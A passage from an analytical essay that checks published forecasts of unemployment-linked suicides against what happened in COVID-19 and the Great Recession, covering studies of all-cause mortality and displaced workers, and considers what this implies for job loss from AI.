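| US, moderate | 5.8%, then 9.3% | 3,235 over two years | 8.1%, then 5.3% |
| US, extreme | 24%, then 18% | 8,164 over two years | 8.1%, then 5.3% |
| Canada, moderate | 7.5%, then 7.2% | 418 over two years | 9.5% in 2020 |
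| Canada, extreme | 16.6%, then 14.9% | 2,114 over two years | 9.5% in 2020 |

The North American totals do not come from multiplying by 1.0%. If they did, a rise in American unemployment from 3.6% to 24% would add about 20% to suicides, but the extreme path adds only 8.5% in 2020. The Canadian paper explains why: McIntyre and Lee took logarithms of both variables, so that suicides depend on the proportional change in unemployment:

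suicides ∝ U^e

The published counts imply that e is 0.043 in all the American projections and 0.234 in all the Canadian ones, so a doubling of unemployment adds 3% to suicides in the United States and 18% in Canada. Both papers report the same coefficient of 1.0% per point. The American projections are close to that when unemployment is low, but the Canadian projections imply nearly 4% for the first added point. With the stated 1.0%, the Canadian forecast would have been about 120 to 810 deaths. Neither paper explains why Canadians should respond five times as strongly as Americans.

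### Unemployment rose and the suicides mostly did not follow

The forecasters' high scenario was 24.7 million lost jobs, but the ILO later estimated that 114 million disappeared in 2020, more than four times as many. Only 33 million of the people who lost those jobs became officially unemployed, and the other 81 million stopped looking for work. World unemployment reached 6.5% (Larson, 2021, *World lost equivalent of 255 mn jobs in 2020*). The 33 million are about 1% of the world's labour force, and on the reconstructed curve a one-point rise to 6.5% goes with about 12,000 more suicides, an increase of 1.5%. Worldwide suicide counts are not accurate enough to detect a change of that size, so the worldwide forecast is practically untestable.

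The American forecast is easier to check. Unemployment rose from under 5% to almost 15% in April 2020 (RWJF 2022) and averaged 8.1% over the year. At 8.1%, McIntyre and Lee's formula gives about 1,800 added suicides in 2020, for a total of about 53,500. The official count was 45,979, about 1,500 fewer than in 2019. Brenner's later figure of 1,200 suicides per percentage point of unemployment would have meant about 5,300 added suicides.

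Most of McIntyre and Lee's error has nothing to do with unemployment. Their projection for 2020 without a recession was already about 5,700 deaths too high, because they extended a twenty-year rise in suicides that had stopped in 2019. That error is about three times the 1,800 additional deaths they forecast from unemployment. The national total is consistent with unemployment having added 1,800 deaths that year while something else prevented more than that.

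In Canada unemployment rose from 5.7% to 9.5%, which by the Canadian formula would have added about 490 suicides in 2020. McIntyre, Lui and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide reduction in Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic*, instead reported a fall from 4,090 suicides in the year to February 2020 to 2,790 in the year after. The later count was provisional. They estimated that the 2020 data were 93% complete, and correcting for that still leaves a drop of 27%. The true drop was probably smaller, because coroners take longer to certify suicides than doctors take to certify most deaths. Deaths from accidental poisoning also rose, and some of these may have been suicides. The count is good evidence against the extreme forecast of a 27% increase, but it doesn't show precisely how far suicides fell.

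### The study of 33 countries

Suicides were already rising in some countries and falling in others before March 2020, so comparing national totals before and after that date is crude. An interrupted time series accounts for existing trends by fitting a model to the months before an event, extending it past the event and comparing its predictions with what happened. *Suicide numbers during the first 9-15 months of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pirkis, Gunnell and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to 25 whole countries and 34 areas within countries, with 852,150 suicides.

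For each place, they fitted a regression to monthly suicide counts, starting in January 2016 where possible, with a time trend and, in most cases, a seasonal cycle. They tried straight and curved trends and kept the model that fitted best. They extended that model from 1 April 2020 to get the expected number of suicides, then divided the actual number by the expected one to get a rate ratio. A ratio of 0.95 means 5% fewer suicides than the earlier trend implied. They did this for the first nine months and, where the data allowed, for 10 to 15 months, and again for each sex and age group.

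Most places showed no evidence of more suicides than expected in any of these analyses, and where numbers differed from expectation, they were more often lower. Suicides were below expectation in nearly every group in England and Wales and in Brazil, and above it in most groups in Japan and New Delhi. At 10 to 15 months, they were above expectation in Queensland but below it in New South Wales, Victoria and Tasmania, possibly because Queensland's population grew and the study used counts instead of rates. Many of the areas with more suicides than expected were in poorer countries, including Kerman Province in Iran and Uttar Pradesh in India, although the Uttar Pradesh sample contained only 38 suicides.

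No sex or age group did consistently worse. Ten to 15 months into the pandemic, there was strong evidence of excess suicides among women in three whole countries and among men in none. Among areas within countries, there was strong evidence of an excess for men in six and for women in two.

Pirkis and colleagues learned of increases, or of declines that had reversed, in Hungary, Spain, Nepal and India too late to include them in their data. The review *COVID-19, new challenges to human safety* gives Hungary's increase as 16.7% against a decade-long downward trend. *Suicide rates before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a meta-analysis covering 34 countries or regions, reports that the rate rose from 18.9 to 25.2 per 100,000 in Nepal and from 3.8 to 6.1 in Thailand. Its pooled rate nevertheless fell slightly, from 11.4 to 10.7, a difference well within chance. Among studies of developed countries,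 *Have Deaths of Despair Risen during the COVID-19 Pandemic?* found ten that showed falling suicides and four that showed no change, with Japan as the main exception.

The number of suicides expected during the pandemic depends heavily on how many earlier years are used to estimate the trend. *Trends in suicide deaths before and after the COVID-19 outbreak in Korea* (Ryu, Nam and colleagues, 2022) projected the trend from 1997 to 2018 data and found significantly more suicides than expected among South Korean women in 2020. Pirkis and colleagues, whose data began in 2016, found fewer than expected among these women 10 to 15 months into the pandemic, because suicides had been rising and the rise slowed.

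The study also provides less evidence about unemployment than its size suggests. Pirkis and colleagues did not include unemployment in their analysis of why countries differed, and in a small country chance variation alone would hide an effect as large as the one forecast. The results rule out the surge that some commentators expected in 2020, but most are compatible with a small effect like those in the cross-country panels.

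### Four explanations for the missing suicides

Glozier et al. (2022), in *What happened to the predicted COVID-19-induced suicide epidemic, and why?*, offered four reasons why the predicted rise in suicides did not happen: governments limited the harm, people were less distressed than the models assumed, the link between downturns and suicide is weaker and less consistent than the models assumed, and suicide is hard to predict.

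Government support reached people on a larger scale than in earlier recessions. Canada paid people who lost their work 2,000 dollars every four weeks for up to 28 weeks. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare found no rise in suicides across three states and, as the Cessnock Advertiser reported, counted wage subsidies and higher unemployment payments among the protective factors. One 2020 model, described in InSight+, had forecast 13.7% more suicides in Australia. But the cross-country evidence that economic support prevented suicides is thin. Pirkis and colleagues scored each country's support from 0 to 100 and found no relation to suicides. That result is inconclusive, because its interval is about 1% either way for each point of the score. For two countries 20 points apart, it allows anything from 18% fewer suicides to 22% more.

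Support also makes the forecasts harder to judge. McIntyre told Dolan (2020), in *Suicide rate projected to increase as unemployment jumps from coronavirus outbreak*, that timely care should prevent many of the projected deaths. A forecast may therefore prove wrong because governments acted on it. That is a fair defence, but if a forecast is considered successful whether or not the deaths occur, evidence cannot correct it.

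The claim about distress looks like the weakest of the four. The Australian institute found that distress rose, particularly among young people, and McIntyre and colleagues report the same for Canada. Works in Progress' *Why didn't suicides rise during Covid?* (2021) describes it as a puzzle that depression rose while suicides fell. According to The Medical Republic's *Lockdown mental health celebrations are premature*, the psychiatrist Juan Carlos d'Abrera objected to Glozier's reading, arguing that low suicide numbers are no sign of good mental health. If distress did rise, the pandemic instead shows that distress in a population can grow a good deal without a rise in suicides, at least for a year or two.

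Glozier's group argue that the link between unemployment and suicide is weak, noting that suicides in Germany and Australia have declined during spells of high unemployment, according to Mad in America's *The Post-Lockdown Suicide Tsunami That Never Came*. They accept that the link exists in the United States. Yet in 2020 unemployment rose more there than in almost any other rich country, and suicides fell. Differences between countries can't explain that fall, so the explanation must be government support or something else that changed that year.

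To support their explanation that suicide is hard to predict, they cite a review of 64 prediction models, most of which had a predictive validity below 0.01 for deaths by suicide. Those models try to identify which individuals will die. National totals are much steadier, usually changing by a few per cent a year. McIntyre and Lee's misjudgment of the American trend supports the explanation better than the review does.

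### Japan

Japan had an increase to explain and hardly any unemployment to explain it with. Batista, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 and suicide in Japan from March 2020 to February 2023*, separated the two. They began with monthly data for sixteen groups, two sexes by eight age bands, from the years before the pandemic:

suicides(t) = level and trend for that calendar month + g·U(t) + error

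They then calculated two paths for suicides from March 2020 onwards. One used the unemployment rate that thirteen Japanese banks and research institutes had forecast before the pandemic, a little under 2.4%. The other used the actual rate, which averaged 0.45 points higher. Over three years, there were 10,848 more suicides than on the path with forecast unemployment. The usual relationship between unemployment and suicide accounts for 840 of these deaths, or 8%, and leaves 10,008 unexplained.

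Women made up about half of the excess suicides, though they had accounted for only about 30% of suicides before the pandemic. Unemployment explained almost none of the excess among women. The excess was proportionally largest among people in their twenties and thirties. Because so many of the dead were young, the excess suicides amounted to about 406,000 lost years of life, close to the 440,000 lost to COVID-19.

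The total is uncertain because it depends on the year the model starts from. Japanese suicides had been falling since about 2010, quickly at first and then more slowly, so a model that starts earlier projects a steeper fall and gives a larger excess. With data from 2010 onward, the excess is 12,889 and unemployment explains 12% of it. With data from 2016 onward, it is 6,264 and unemployment explains under 1%. In the 34-region meta-analysis, the suicide rate rose by only about 2%, from 16.4 to 16.7 per 100,000. Much of the excess reflects the end of a decline that people had expected to continue.

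Batista and colleagues state that their split assumes unemployment had its normal effect. If job loss became more dangerous during the pandemic, the extra deaths would be counted in the unexplained part. The 840 deaths they attribute to unemployment amount to roughly 3% more suicides a year per percentage point of unemployment. To account for the whole excess, each point would have to add about 40%.

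Ando and Furuichi (2022), in *The association of COVID-19 employment shocks with suicide and safety net use*, compared Japan's 47 prefectures by how sharply unemployment rose in the second quarter of 2020. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with 37% more suicides in July 2020, 61% more among women and 27% more among men. Ando and Furuichi also note that contingent workers, who bore much of the job loss, often did not qualify for unemployment insurance.

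That 37% should not be extended over three years, because it comes from the month with the largest estimate and rests on prefecture unemployment rates that the statistics bureau itself calls imprecise. The hardest-hit prefectures were big cities and tourist areas, where the pandemic also disrupted the rest of life most, and Ando and Furuichi treat their result mainly as a correlation. *Suicides Mortality of Unemployed Individuals Becomes a Serious Public Health Concern*, which sorts Japanese suicides by employment status, found that when the pandemic broke out the rate rose only among employed women, not among unemployed people of either sex. Some of those women may have lost shifts or pay, which the unemployment rate would miss. Batista and colleagues list other possible causes, including loneliness, domestic violence and publicity about the deaths of well-known actors, but do not estimate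 how many deaths each caused.

A forecast using Japan's actual unemployment and the common assumption that suicides rise 1% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment would have predicted about 90 added suicides a year. The estimated excess was about 3,600 a year. The method therefore predicted far too few deaths in Japan, and in the United States it predicted added deaths that did not appear in the totals.

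### How far this carries over to job loss from AI

Job loss in 2020 was unusual in ways that mostly made it easier to bear. In April 2020 nearly four in five unemployed Americans were on temporary layoff and expected to be called back. Workers sent home by a public health order also had little reason to see the loss as a judgement on their skills, and Pirkis and colleagues suggest that community support for people who were struggling may have protected some of them. Many rich countries also provided exceptionally generous income support. Someone whose occupation AI has taken over might have none of these advantages, so the fact that the forecast suicides did not occur in 2020 is weak reassurance about permanent displacement.

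The pandemic was in one respect a harsher test than AI would be if it displaced people over a decade. Some of the cross-country studies found more harm per percentage point when unemployment rises fast, and it has rarely risen faster than in 2020. Even so, the forecasts were too high in most rich countries.

A wrong baseline like McIntyre and Lee's would distort an estimate of the mortality cost of AI job loss only modestly, because the estimate depends on the number of added deaths, not the total. But it would make the estimate impossible to check afterwards. Extending their 1.85% yearly growth over twenty years, the horizon the Effective Altruism Forum contributor chose, would put American suicides at about 70,000 a year before AI had any effect, against roughly 48,000 if the rate stayed flat.

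According to the ILO's figures, of every seven people who lost work in 2020, about two became unemployed and five left the labour force. This matters for estimating deaths from job loss, because estimates often rely on the number of extra deaths per percentage point of unemployment. Applying that rate to all seven gives three and a half times as many deaths as applying it only to the two who became unemployed, but the lower estimate omits any harm to the five who left the labour force.

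## Local recessions and deaths from all causes

Fewer than 2% of American deaths are suicides, so a study that counts only suicides could miss most of a recession's effect on mortality. Most studies that count all deaths find that death rates fall when unemployment rises. Economists call this procyclical mortality, because death rates rise in booms and fall in recessions. Ogburn and Thomas reported it for the United States in 1922, but most people still believed that recessions damaged health until Christopher Ruhm studied the question in the 1990s.

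### Ruhm's comparison of American states

Ruhm's best-known study, *Are Recessions Good For Your Health?*, circulated in 1996 and appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2000. It uses a fixed-effects panel of American states from 1972 to 1991, with a constant for each state and each year. In effect, it compares, say, Michigan's death rate with other states' in years when Michigan's unemployment rose more than theirs.

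*Health Effects of Economic Crises* (Ruhm, 2015) recounts that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.5% fewer deaths from all causes. Deaths in motor vehicle accidents fell by 3.0% and deaths from heart and circulatory disease by 0.5%. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia, liver disease, homicide and other accidents also fell, while cancer deaths did not change. Suicides rose by 1.3%, which Ruhm took as a sign that physical and mental health move in opposite directions when the economy weakens.

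Ruhm uses unemployment as an indicator of the whole local economy, including how much people drive, how hard they work and how much smoke factories emit. His estimates do not measure the risk to people who lose their jobs, whose own risk of death can rise.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in German states, Spanish and Canadian provinces, Mexican states and panels of rich countries. But *The long-term effect of the Great Recession on European mortality*, which surveys this literature, lists mixed results for Sweden and one French study that found no such pattern.

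### Ruhm's later doubts

In *Recessions, Healthy No More?*, Ruhm (2013) tested whether his earlier result had lasted, using state data for 1976 to 2009 and allowing the effect of unemployment to change linearly over time. At the start of the period, a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.54% fewer deaths. By the end, it was associated with 0.08% more, which is indistinguishable from zero. A one-point rise corresponded to about 12,300 fewer deaths a year in the late 1970s and about 1,000 more in the late 2000s. The published version (2015) added data for 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

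Deaths on the roads and from heart disease still fell when unemployment rose, but deaths from some other causes had begun to rise. The largest change was in accidental poisoning, mainly drug overdoses. Among people under 45, a one-point rise in unemployment was associated with 2.7% fewer of these deaths in 1976 and 15.4% more in 2009. Cancer deaths also began to rise with unemployment, perhaps because treatment had become more expensive and fewer people could afford all of it. The increase in suicides for each point of unemployment grew from 0.9% to 2.4%. At 2.4%, a one-point rise would mean about 1,200 extra suicides a year in the United States today, the same as Brenner's later estimate.

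The 2009 figures come from the end of a fitted line, not from deaths in 2009 alone. Ruhm also found that estimates from short study periods are unreliable. With five-year windows, the estimated effect of a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment on deaths from all causes changed from +0.55% for 1995–1999 to −1.16% for 1999–2003. He recommends at least 15 years of data, far more than many studies of the 2007–2009 recession have.

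### Hard-hit and lightly hit areas in the Great Recession

The strongest evidence now comes from *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025), which studies the Great Recession of 2007–2009 in the United States. It divides the country into 741 commuting zones, groups of counties that approximate local labour markets, and measures how much unemployment rose in each between 2007 and 2009. The median rise was 4.6 percentage points. The rise averaged 2.9 points in the least affected quarter of zones and 6.7 in the most affected quarter. Florida, Nevada and Michigan were among the worst-hit states, while most of Texas and the Dakotas had much smaller rises.

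They then asked whether death rates, adjusted for age, changed more in the zones with the larger shocks:

ln M(c,t) = a(c) + y(t) + b(t)·SHOCK(c) + error

Here M(c,t) is the death rate in zone c and year t, a(c) and y(t) are constants for each zone and year, and SHOCK(c) is the rise in the zone's unemployment between 2007 and 2009. The shock's coefficient, b(t), varies by year and is measured relative to 2006. Ruhm's regression links deaths to unemployment in the same year, whereas this one estimates the effect of a single shock over a decade, whether or not local unemployment has recovered.

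Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered the death rate by 0.50% in 2007–2009, with a confidence interval from about 0.2% to 0.8%. The estimate for 2010–2016 was 0.58%, but its interval just includes zero. At 0.5% per point, the typical shock of 4.6 points implies 2.3% lower mortality each year. The United States then had about 2.4 million deaths a year, so that is some 56,000 fewer. Finkelstein and colleagues calculate that a shock of this size, lasting ten years, would give one in 25 people aged 55 an extra year of life.

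When the team surveyed more than 300 experts in 2023, only 27% predicted that the recession had lowered American mortality, while half predicted an increase.

Migration could bias this result. If people left the hard-hit areas and official population estimates missed it, deaths would fall there because fewer people were left to die. To check, the researchers assigned older people on Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65, to the place where they lived in 2003, even if they later moved. The effect shrank from 0.51% to 0.37% per point but remained significant. The cancer death rate also did not change with the shock, though it should have if the population figures had been wrong.

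A smaller concern is that mortality had been rising slightly before the recession in the zones it later hit hardest, relative to the others. Finkelstein and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since the rise might have continued without the recession. But the rise might also have reversed by itself, in which case the recession did not cause some of the later fall in mortality.

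### Who lived longer, and why

People aged 65 and over accounted for 74% of the averted deaths, close to their 72.5% share of all deaths. Death rates fell by a similar percentage among older and younger adults, but this averted many more deaths among older people because their death rate is much higher. Heart and circulatory disease accounted for nearly half of the averted deaths and road accidents for about 7%. The whole fall was among people with a high school diploma or less, with no detectable change among people with more education.

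Three-quarters of the averted deaths were among people over 65, whose incomes the recession barely affected, so those deaths cannot be due to workers having more free time and less stress. Deaths also fell immediately, whereas quitting smoking or exercising more lowers mortality over many years. Finkelstein and colleagues could not confirm an earlier idea that nursing homes find better staff when other jobs are scarce. Staffing did not improve in the hard-hit areas, and mortality fell by the same 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment among older people who had recently been in a nursing home and those who had not.

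Their preferred explanation is cleaner air. Factories, power stations and traffic emit fine particles that enter the lungs and the bloodstream, and all of them slow down in a recession. Each point of unemployment reduced the concentration of these particles by about 1.7% of its 2006 average, and the reduction lasted until the data end in 2016. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated in three ways how much of the fall in mortality this explains:

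- They multiplied the fall in pollution by an existing estimate of how many older people die because of one more day of polluted air. This explained 17% to 35% of the fall in deaths, on the assumption, which they call heroic, that a year of exposure does 365 times the harm of a day.
- They added each county's change in pollution to the regression. The effect of unemployment on mortality shrank from 0.50% to 0.39% per point, so pollution explained about a fifth. Errors in measuring pollution would make this too low.
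- They used only the part of the change in a county's air that came from recessions in counties upwind, outside its own labour market. On this test pollution could explain the entire fall.

The third test assumes that a slump upwind affects deaths in a county only through the county's air, but trade also links neighbouring economies. The claim that air quality explains at least a fifth of the effect is therefore much better supported than the claim that it explains all of it.

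### Nationwide effects and very large recessions

Comparing areas cannot reveal an effect that was the same in all of them. If the stock market crash of 2008 had raised death rates by 1% everywhere, the constant for each year would have absorbed the extra deaths, and the difference between Nevada and Texas would not have changed. Economists call this the missing intercept. It may matter here because the long decline in American mortality slowed after the recession in hard-hit and lightly hit areas alike. Finkelstein and colleagues cannot tell whether the recession or something else, such as slower medical progress, caused this. They did find that national death rates from 1969 to 2019 fell even more steeply when unemployment rose, but that finding comes from a single national time series, the kind of evidence that misled Brenner.

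The design also misses part of the harm from falling house prices, because they did not track job losses exactly. *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the same paper, cites a study of four states that found more foreclosures in a neighbourhood led to more visits to hospitals and emergency rooms.

In *Economic Conditions and Mortality*, Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney (2016) studied 32 countries using data going back 200 years. They found that small booms, but not large ones, raise mortality in the short run, and that people who were young during a boom have lower mortality as adults. According to Finkelstein and colleagues, Cutler's team also concluded that small recessions are associated with lower mortality and large ones with higher mortality.

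Finkelstein and colleagues looked for such a reversal and did not find one. The effect per point was about the same in zones with above-average and below-average shocks. But most of their zones had rises of roughly 3 to 7 points, and nothing in their data resembles 20% unemployment across a whole country. Spain comes closer. Tapia Granados studied its provinces from 1980 to 1997, when unemployment ranged from 7% to 24%, and found 0.11% fewer deaths for each extra point. (Ruhm reports that a typical swing of 7.2 points therefore lowered mortality by about 8%, but on these numbers it is 0.8%.)

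The effect of an economic crisis on health depends heavily on what else changes. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by 6.6 years between 1989 and 1994 as the Soviet Union broke up, and researchers attribute much of the fall to cheaper alcohol and to stress. In Iceland, the prices of alcohol and tobacco rose by 40% to 50% after the 2008 banking collapse, and people drank and smoked less. The difference in alcohol prices partly explains why the two crises had opposite effects on health.

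The American estimate is therefore not a reliable guide to a very large shock. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor considered a rise in unemployment from 4% to 20%. If each percentage point lowers the death rate by 0.5%, that rise would prevent about 250,000 American deaths a year, whereas the contributor predicted at least 590,000 extra deaths. Both figures rely on a relationship from ordinary recessions, applied far outside the range in which anyone has observed it.

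Halliday (2013), in *Unemployment and Mortality*, followed more than 16,000 Americans for up to ten years and found that people of working age had a higher risk of death when their local labour market was poor. This conflicts with Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that deaths fell at working age too. A fall in total deaths alone could be consistent with Halliday's result, since most deaths are among older people.

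### Suicide in the Great Recession

Finkelstein and colleagues also found that suicide fell modestly in 2007–2009. In 2010–2016, each percentage point of the earlier rise in unemployment was associated with 1.7% fewer suicides (interval about 0.7% to 2.7%), or nearly 8% fewer for the typical shock of 4.6 points. Deaths of despair, meaning deaths from suicide, drug overdoses and alcohol-related liver disease, fell by 1.4% per point.

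Most other studies of the period suggest the opposite. Harper and colleagues, whose 2015 study Finkelstein and colleagues cite, found that suicides in American states rose in the same years as unemployment. Ruhm describes a study of 34 rich countries from 1997 to 2011 in which each percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.18% fewer deaths overall but more suicides. Another study, of 23 European Union countries from 2003 to 2010, also found fewer deaths from most causes but more suicides. It estimated that total deaths fell by 2.6% to 3.7% for each point, but the estimate shrank by more than two-thirds when the researchers added data from the 1990s. Studies of American cities in the Great Depression also found that total mortality fell and suicide rose.

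Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The state panels measure whether suicides are high in the years when unemployment is high. Finkelstein and colleagues test whether places that had a large shock in 2007–2009 had fewer suicides years later, when many people were back in work. Suicides could rise briefly with unemployment and then fall below their earlier level. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimated fall in suicides began while unemployment was still rising.

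Pollution may be another part of the explanation. Finkelstein and colleagues cite studies in which fine particles worsen mental health and raise suicide rates, so cleaner air could have offset some of the harm from lost work. Ruhm's analysis gives some support to an offset. He found that severe national recessions lowered total mortality about twice as much as the rise in unemployment alone would predict, and roughly cancelled the usual rise in suicides. He calls these conclusions tentative, and found no consistent pattern for severe recessions in individual states.

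Neither explanation deals with the missing intercept. The American suicide rate was rising throughout these years. If fear of losing work or savings spread across the country and contributed to that rise, it would have affected lightly hit areas too, and the comparison between areas would not show it. The result is good evidence that suicide did not rise more where more jobs disappeared, but much weaker evidence that the recession as a whole reduced suicide.

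### What people would pay to avoid recessions

If recessions lower the risk of death, they harm people less overall than the loss of income alone would. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate how much less by adding mortality to an economic model by Tom Krebs. The calculation has four steps.

1. *Income.* Each year the economy is either normal or in recession, with equal chances. In a normal year a worker has a 3% chance of displacement and then loses 9% of income. In a recession the chance is 5% and the loss 21%. The loss is lasting, and people spend exactly what they earn. The model raises the income of everyone else just enough to keep the average unchanged, so a recession costs people only through added risk.

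2. *The value of being alive.* People gain from what they consume and from each year they live. In the main version, an extra year of life is worth $250,000 to someone who consumes $50,000 a year, or five times annual consumption.

3. *Mortality.* A typical recession raises unemployment by 3.1 points. At 0.5% a point, that lowers the risk of death by about 1.5% at every age.

4. *Comparison.* A simulation of many lifetimes gives the share of yearly consumption that would compensate a person for living in a world with recessions instead of one without them.

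If recessions did not affect mortality, a 45-year-old would pay 2.00% of consumption every year, about $1,000, to be rid of them. Once mortality is included, the figure falls to 0.91%, or about $455. A simplified formula from the paper explains the size of the drop:

cost with mortality ≈ cost without − dT × (V/c + 1/(γ − 1))

Here dT is the proportional gain in remaining life expectancy, V/c is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, and γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. With V/c at 5 and γ at 2, the bracket equals 6. The cost fell by 1.09 points, so dT must be about 0.18%, which for a 45-year-old is roughly three extra weeks of life. A gain this small matters because the loss it is weighed against is only 2% of consumption, and in the model time alive is worth five times the consumption it contains.

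Older people gain more because their risk of death is higher, so the same percentage cut in that risk extends their remaining life by a larger proportion. In the model, recessions are beneficial on balance from about age 55. A 65-year-old would be worse off by the equivalent of 1.15% of consumption if recessions disappeared.

For a 35-year-old, including mortality lowers the cost of recessions by 0.30 points if a year of life is valued at $100,000 and by 1.16 points if it is valued at $400,000. The model leaves out lower job satisfaction, cuts to public spending on education and the lasting damage to people who start their careers in a recession. More fundamentally, it describes national recessions but takes its mortality figure from differences between local ones. If the nationwide effect this misses raises mortality, the true reduction in cost is smaller and may be zero.

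### Counting suicides or counting all deaths

The table gives a dollar value for one extra percentage point of unemployment lasting a year, using the same figures as before: 49,000 suicides, 3.1 million deaths and $10 million per death.

| Estimate | Suicides | Cost, suicides only | All deaths | Cost, all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhm, 1972–1991 | 640 more | $6 billion | 15,500 fewer | saves $155 billion |
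| Ruhm, line at 2009 | 1,200 more | $12 billion | 2,500 more, not significant | $25 billion |
| Finkelstein and colleagues, 2010–2016 | 830 fewer | saves $8 billion | 18,000 fewer, interval includes zero | saves $180 billion |

In the first row, one set of regressions on the same states and years gives a cost of $6 billion for suicides alone and a saving of $155 billion for deaths from all causes. Someone could therefore quote Ruhm correctly to argue either that unemployment kills or that it is harmless.

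Counting years of life instead of deaths narrows the gap but does not close it. Suppose each suicide shortens a life by 40 years and each averted death, usually of an older person, adds only 10. Then the first row has about 26,000 years lost to suicide and 155,000 gained overall.

But much of this reduction in deaths is among retired people who breathe cleaner air because a factory has closed, so it is not a benefit of losing a job. A government could prevent the same deaths by regulating the factory's emissions, without anyone being laid off. Subtracting them from the harm to displaced workers gives the net effect of an industrial slump, which is a poor guide to a shock that removes jobs but leaves factory emissions and traffic unchanged.

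Finkelstein and colleagues also note that their estimate is already net of any deaths that job loss causes, so people who kept their jobs must have gained more than the average. They conclude that a recession that displaced unusually many long-serving workers would probably reduce mortality by less than the Great Recession did, and might even raise it.

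## Following people who lost their jobs

To learn how losing a job affects a person, researchers have to follow individuals instead of regions. The Nordic countries are good places to do this because their governments keep registers of every resident's jobs, hospital stays and cause of death. Researchers can link these records through a personal identity number to see who worked at a given plant in 1990, whether it closed, and which of its workers were still alive thirty years later.

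### Why researchers look for plant closures

Studying plant closures largely avoids the problem of selection by ill health, because everyone loses their job regardless of their health. If these workers were no sicker beforehand than similar workers elsewhere, any gap in death rates that opens afterwards is probably due to the job loss.

Workers at failing firms may already have been sicker than others, because such firms may pay badly or do dirty and dangerous work. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2022) tested for this using plants that closed in Finland between 1991 and 1993, when the loss of Soviet trade drove unemployment from 3.5% to over 16%. Before the closures, men at these plants had gone into hospital for mental illness or alcohol-related conditions no more often than other men. Death rates before the closures are harder to compare, because a worker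 has to be alive to lose a job. The study therefore counted deaths among everyone employed at the plants three years before they closed. Until the closures, these workers died at the same rate as workers at plants that stayed open.

Many researchers also use mass layoffs, in which a firm sheds perhaps a third or half of its staff. The employer chooses whom to lay off, and may choose the least productive workers, some of whom are ill. To avoid this bias, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, compared everyone at shrinking firms, including the people who stayed, with everyone at stable firms. If the layoffs had only separated sick workers from healthy ones, deaths among all the workers at shrinking firms would not have risen, but they did. Dividing the increase by 0.3, roughly the share of workers who lost their jobs in a mass layoff, gave an effect about as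 large as the one found by comparing individuals. This calculation assumes that the layoffs didn't harm the people who stayed. An earlier Finnish study of workers who kept their jobs in downsized workplaces supports that assumption.

The records can also make it hard to tell who was displaced. A man who dies in the year his firm shrinks disappears from the payroll and looks like a displaced worker, so Sullivan and von Wachter excluded all such deaths. A plant that merges with another can look as if it has closed. Gathmann's team therefore did not count a closure if 70% or more of the workers were together at one other plant the next year. Workers who can find a better job often leave a failing firm early, and those who stay are then a less healthy group, so the team also counted those who left in the year before a closure as displaced.

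### How many more of them die

Sullivan and von Wachter took a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's unemployment insurance records and kept 21,573 men who had worked for one employer from 1974 through 1979, at a firm with at least 50 staff. Between 1980 and 1986, 7,256 of them left a firm that had shrunk by 30% or more. They used Social Security records to find out which of the men had died by 2006.

From 1987 to 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 other men. After adjusting for age and earlier earnings, Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that displacement raised the risk of death by 50% to 100% in the first years and by 10% to 15% twenty years later. The average increase over the whole period was about 17%. They found little effect on men displaced close to retirement.

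If the later increase lasts for life, a man displaced at 40 loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Adult death rates rise by roughly 10% with each year of age, so a permanent 10% to 15% increase in his death rate is like being a year or so older.

These men had lost more than most people who lose a job. They had worked for the same employer for many years in a state whose steel industry was collapsing, and in the year after displacement they earned about 40% less than they otherwise would have. Eleven years later they still earned about 15% less. Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their results may overstate the effect on mortality for a typical displaced worker.

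The largest study, *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement* (Zellers, Azzi and colleagues, 2024), followed 590,823 private-sector workers in Finland aged 25 to 55. Of these, 114,257 lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994 in closures or in layoffs of at least half the workforce. By the end of 2020, 93,199 people in the sample had died. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time and can be read like a relative risk, was 1.17 for displaced workers for the years to 2000, 1.12 to 2010 and 1.09 to 2020, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.10 for the last figure. Each figure averages over all the years since 1990, so the gap in the last decade must have been smaller than 9%.

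That narrow interval does not reflect the main uncertainty, which is whether the study adjusted for enough. Before any adjustment, the ratio for the period up to 2000 was 1.26. Adjusting for age, sex, education, marital status and children removed about a third of the excess. Zellers and colleagues had no measure of health before the job loss, and adjusting for that might have removed more.

The risk was highest for people who lost their jobs in 1990 or 1991, and people displaced in 1994 had no added risk. Maczulskij (2025), a member of the team, suggests in the Finnish-language brief *Suomen 1990-luvun laman vaikutukset kuolleisuuteen näkyvät vielä 2020-luvulla* that the first group had to look for work throughout the slump, while those displaced in 1994 lost their jobs as the economy recovered. Losing a job may also carry less stigma when neighbours have lost theirs too. Selection could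 produce the same pattern, because few firms were failing in 1990 and the workers at those firms may have been less typical of the workforce.

Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues (2025) studied couples in the same recession and estimate 1,100 additional deaths for every 100,000 displaced men, 40% of them among the men's partners. This figure covers twenty years, but the abstract doesn't state the period, so a reader could mistake it for a yearly rate. The 2022 draft gives 110 additional deaths per 10,000 displaced men over the twenty years, 69 among the men and 41 among their partners. The total over the first five years was 24. The twenty-year total averages about 55 additional deaths a year per 100,000 displaced men, about 35 of them among the men themselves.

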